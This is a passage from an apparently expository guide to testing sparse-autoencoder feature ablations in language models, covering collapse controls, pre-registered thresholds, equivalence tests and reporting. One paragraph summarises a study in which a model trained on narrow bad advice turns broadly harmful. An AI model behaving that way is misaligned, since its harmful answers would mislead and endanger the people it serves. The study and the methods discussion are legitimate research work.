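|---|---|---|
| Target and control both collapse | An ablation of this size breaks the model. The result says almost nothing about the account. | Remove less, or restore general-purpose features. |
| Only the target collapses | The model needs some of these features to write. Whether they produce the habit is still open. | Halve the set to find those features, and measure loss on texts with and without the habit. |
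| Target stays fluent, behaviour goes | The features contribute to the habit, if the controls leave it in place. | Test unrelated abilities, then test sufficiency with a general background restored. |
| Target stays fluent, behaviour stays | The features are not necessary. Any contribution is negligible only if an equivalence test shows it. | Run a positive control, then look for duplicates and self-repair. |

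#### If only the target collapses

When matched controls stay fluent, the 0.90 and 0.95 no longer apply, because they depend on the ablation being large enough to break the model whatever the features do, and this one isn't. The collapse must have something to do with these particular features. But they may serve general writing ability as well as the habit, or instead of it, so the collapse isn't necessarily evidence for the account.

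Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the model needs the forty for writing in general, whether or not they produce the habit. The middle column below gives the probability that the target collapses when the controls don't.

| What the forty features do | Before | Probability of collapse | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the habit only | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Produce the habit and support general writing | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
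| Support general writing only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The probability that the forty features produce the habit is still 0.50, but the probability that the model needs them for general writing has risen from 0.20 to 0.82. The probability that they produce the habit and little else, which is the version of the account most researchers would have in mind, has dropped from 0.40 to 0.09. If she also suspects that her selection method tends to pick up general-purpose features when it goes wrong, she might double the chance of a general role to 40% for the case where the account is false. Her probability that the account is true would then fall to 0.36.

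The narrative study is a milder real case, since its targeted ablation produced more degenerate text than its random ones. Liu and colleagues also measured how much each ablation raised the prediction loss on 394 texts that people had rated for narrativity and that were not used to choose the features. In Gemma, the rise in loss correlated with narrativity at 0.86 under the targeted ablation and 0.07 under the random ones. Purely general damage would not correlate so strongly with narrativity. But the correlation doesn't show how much the loss rose on the less narrative texts, so the features may also have a general role.

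#### If the behaviour goes and the text stays fluent

Even this result needs a test of other abilities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a model that becomes harmful on many subjects after training on bad advice about one. Removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout that training cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, and removing random directions changed nothing. But the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it was less selective than the coherence score and random control suggested.

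Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* reports that tests of this kind are rare for single features. It considers three interventions on each of three kinds of task (the labelled one, a related one and an unrelated one). Even for the best-studied features, it finds data for only two of the nine combinations, both on the labelled task.

### Can an account escape refutation?

If a collapse never counts against an account, its defender could keep running ablations that break the model and dismiss every failure as damage. Popper had a similar complaint about Adler's psychology, as Error Statistics' *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) recounts: Adler's followers could explain any behaviour at all as the effect of an inferiority complex. The objection is fair if the researcher decides what counts as damage after seeing the result. She therefore writes down the following before she runs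 the removal test:

- The test counts only if at most 5% of the answers are degenerate, and at most two percentage points more than in the average control.
- The smallest effect of interest is a change of ten percentage points in the rate of comparisons.
- Each arm gets 400 different requests, and there are 19 control sets.
- If removing all forty breaks the text, she will try the twenty most active and then the ten most active. If those tests collapse too, she will call the account unsupported.

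She also has to settle on a rule for detecting degenerate text, and should test it on known loops first. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. These criteria would miss "of the patient of the patient" however long it went on, because no word directly follows itself. The study reports a loop that was missed because separators stood between the repetitions.

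The choice of layer needs the same protection. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) objects to picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there. It recommends using separate data to choose the layer by what its activations represent, and fixing that choice before looking at any intervention's effects.

Rules like these can void an apparent success as well as a failure, so they don't simply protect the hypothesis. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) edited the training text of small models to weaken the evidence for a rule about pronouns, and predicted that the models would lose the rule. At one of three edit strengths, all three models lost it, as predicted. But the edit had also damaged two unrelated abilities in two of the models, so Li and Sreedhar's own scoring rules required them to declare the prediction unscoreable.

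*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) goes further, with a decision rule that the researchers fixed in advance. The rule allows a clean negative only if the instrument worked. When neither a pass nor a clean negative is possible, the researchers must state what blocked the verdict and what would remove the block. For a looping model, the block is its lack of fluency. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a numerical threshold also stops researchers from retreating to a weaker claim without admitting it.

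The isolation test left her belief at 0.49, where it started, so the verdict is "unsupported". Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, separates claims that are probable from claims that are well tested, and holds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, requires that the test would probably have found evidence of a flaw if there was one. An isolation test in which the output loops for every set of forty features can't do that. An account that has faced only such tests hasn't been refuted, but there is no reason to rely on it either.

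### Testing for a negligible effect

The removal test gives readable text.

| Arm | Fluent with comparison | Fluent without | Degenerate | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 280 | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| The forty removed | 272 | 118 | 6 | 4 |
| Forty random features removed (average) | 278 | 113 | 5 | 4 |

Degenerate answers make up 1.5% of the target arm, well within the limit. The rate of comparisons fell from 70% to 68%, and an ordinary significance test gives p = 0.54. Reporting this as "no effect" would be a mistake, because a high p-value can mean either that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to detect it, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

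Equivalence testing separates the two. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests. In this case, one takes as its null hypothesis that removing the features lowers the rate by ten points or more, and the other that it raises the rate by ten points or more. If the data reject both at the 5% level, any remaining effect is smaller than the smallest one of interest. The same decision follows from checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. (It is 90% and not 95% because each test puts its 5% at one end.)

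The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.68 × 0.32/400) ≈ 0.033

and the interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 3.3 percentage points, or about −7.4 to +3.4. It lies within the bounds, so the effect is negligible by her definition. Unreadable answers don't change this. Even if all eight in the intact arm would have contained a comparison and none of the ten in the target arm would have, the difference would be −4 points and the interval would reach only −9.3.

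#### Choosing the bounds and the sample size

The result depends on the ten-point bound, so she has to justify it. Tomek and colleagues give an example from physiology. If muscle fatigue of a certain size would require a change in acidity of about 0.3 pH units, a change within ±0.1 is too small to explain it. Similarly, she would not say that the forty features "produce" the habit unless removing them lowered the rate by at least 30 points, so she sets the bound at a third of that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying the bounds beforehand. If she chose them after seeing −7.4, she could make almost any result pass.

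The bounds determine the sample size. If the features truly have no effect, 400 requests per arm give about an 85% chance that the interval fits between −10 and +10 points. With 100 requests it would be too wide even if the two rates were identical at 70%, extending 10.7 points on either side of zero. Collecting several answers to each of a few requests can't replace using more distinct requests, because answers to the same request tend to be alike, which is why Nadaf treats each distinct prompt as the unit of analysis.

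*Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) classifies a result as positive if the interval excludes zero, negative if it includes zero and lies entirely within the bounds, and inconclusive otherwise. With 100 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −13 to +9, which is inconclusive. A very large experiment can produce an interval such as −3 to −1, which excludes zero but still lies within the bounds. This counts as positive, but the researcher should describe it as a real effect too small to matter for her account.

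#### The verdict

A negligible effect counts against the account only if a positive control shows that the ablation worked. Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, recommend planning such checks before the study begins. Tiwari and colleagues had a positive control for their probe-only features. Removing these features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, so the ablation had clearly changed the activations even though few answers flipped.

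The researcher uses the same code to remove a feature already known to affect bulleted lists, and the share of answers with lists falls from 55% to 12%. She also removes 110 likely duplicates along with the forty features, and 275 of the 400 answers still contain a comparison. These two checks justify assigning a probability of 0.10 to fluent answers with no effect on comparisons if her account is true. Without them, 0.40 might be more realistic, and her belief in the account would have fallen to 0.33 instead of 0.11.

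Her final statement reads: "In this model, removing these forty features changes the rate of everyday comparisons by less than ten percentage points, so they are not necessary for the habit. We do not know whether they are sufficient, because the isolation test produced loops both with these features and with random ones."

### What to report

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should say whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, and list its assumptions. They also want papers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They examined ten papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions. Their larger survey of thirty covers only abstracts and basic details, so it reveals little about the main texts. Their proposal also applies to negative results, because these rest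 on assumptions about what the ablation removed.

For a failed ablation, a report should disclose:

- The exact claim, including whether it concerns necessity, sufficiency or contribution, and what result would have counted against it.
- The SAE, its layer, size and training seed, and how well it reconstructs the activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that some features rarely reappear when researchers retrain an SAE with another seed, although such features tend to occupy the same region of activation space. A result for forty unstable features may therefore not carry over to another dictionary.
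- The replacement value, the treatment of the error term, the positions and layers ablated, the decoding settings, and the amount removed, both in active features per token and in relative change.
- All four audit counts for every arm, with the unedited outputs.
- How the random sets were matched, how many there were, and the result for each one, not just the average.
- The thresholds and sample sizes, the date on which the researcher fixed them, and every later departure from the plan.
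- Every ablation attempted, including those that collapsed.
- Which parts of the claim failed a fluent test, which parts no fluent test has reached, and what blocked the missing tests.
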